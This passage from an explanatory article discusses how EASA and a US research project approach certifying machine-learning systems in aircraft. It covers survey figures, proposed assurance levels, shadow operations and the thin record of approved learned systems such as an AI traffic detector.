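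EASA surveyed aviation professionals, and 66.7 per cent rejected at least one AI scenario, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. That figure would include anyone who rejected one scenario and accepted the rest, so it does not show that two-thirds oppose AI in aviation.

According to the mefby post, under Proposed Issue 03 a system that makes operations safer overall could also qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for functions whose failure would be catastrophic. This could save lives if the stricter requirements would keep a useful warning system out of cockpits. But the applicant would need good evidence of the benefit before the system had a service record. Some could come from "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to gather data. If a detector ran without alerting pilots, the data would help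 show how accurate it was, but not how pilots would respond to it.

### Few approvals to learn from

The authorities' documents are good evidence of what regulators, and the companies working with them, expect developers to prove, but much weaker evidence that meeting these expectations makes a learned system safe. Learning assurance has no record comparable to conventional airborne software's decades of service, although even for conventional software nobody can say which parts of the process are responsible for that record.

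*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026, is the final report of a US research project that ran from 2021 to 2024. It describes great potential in learned flight control and collision avoidance, but also the same uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

CAPA reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said the agency had worked on several certification projects, including an AI-based traffic detector that it might certify early in 2026. EASA's September summary of its AI work lists guidance, research and consultations but no approved airborne system. Even if EASA has since approved the detector, it would be a limited precedent for a learned flight controller, because a crew can check a traffic warning against other information before acting, whereas a controller's mistake moves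 the aircraft immediately.
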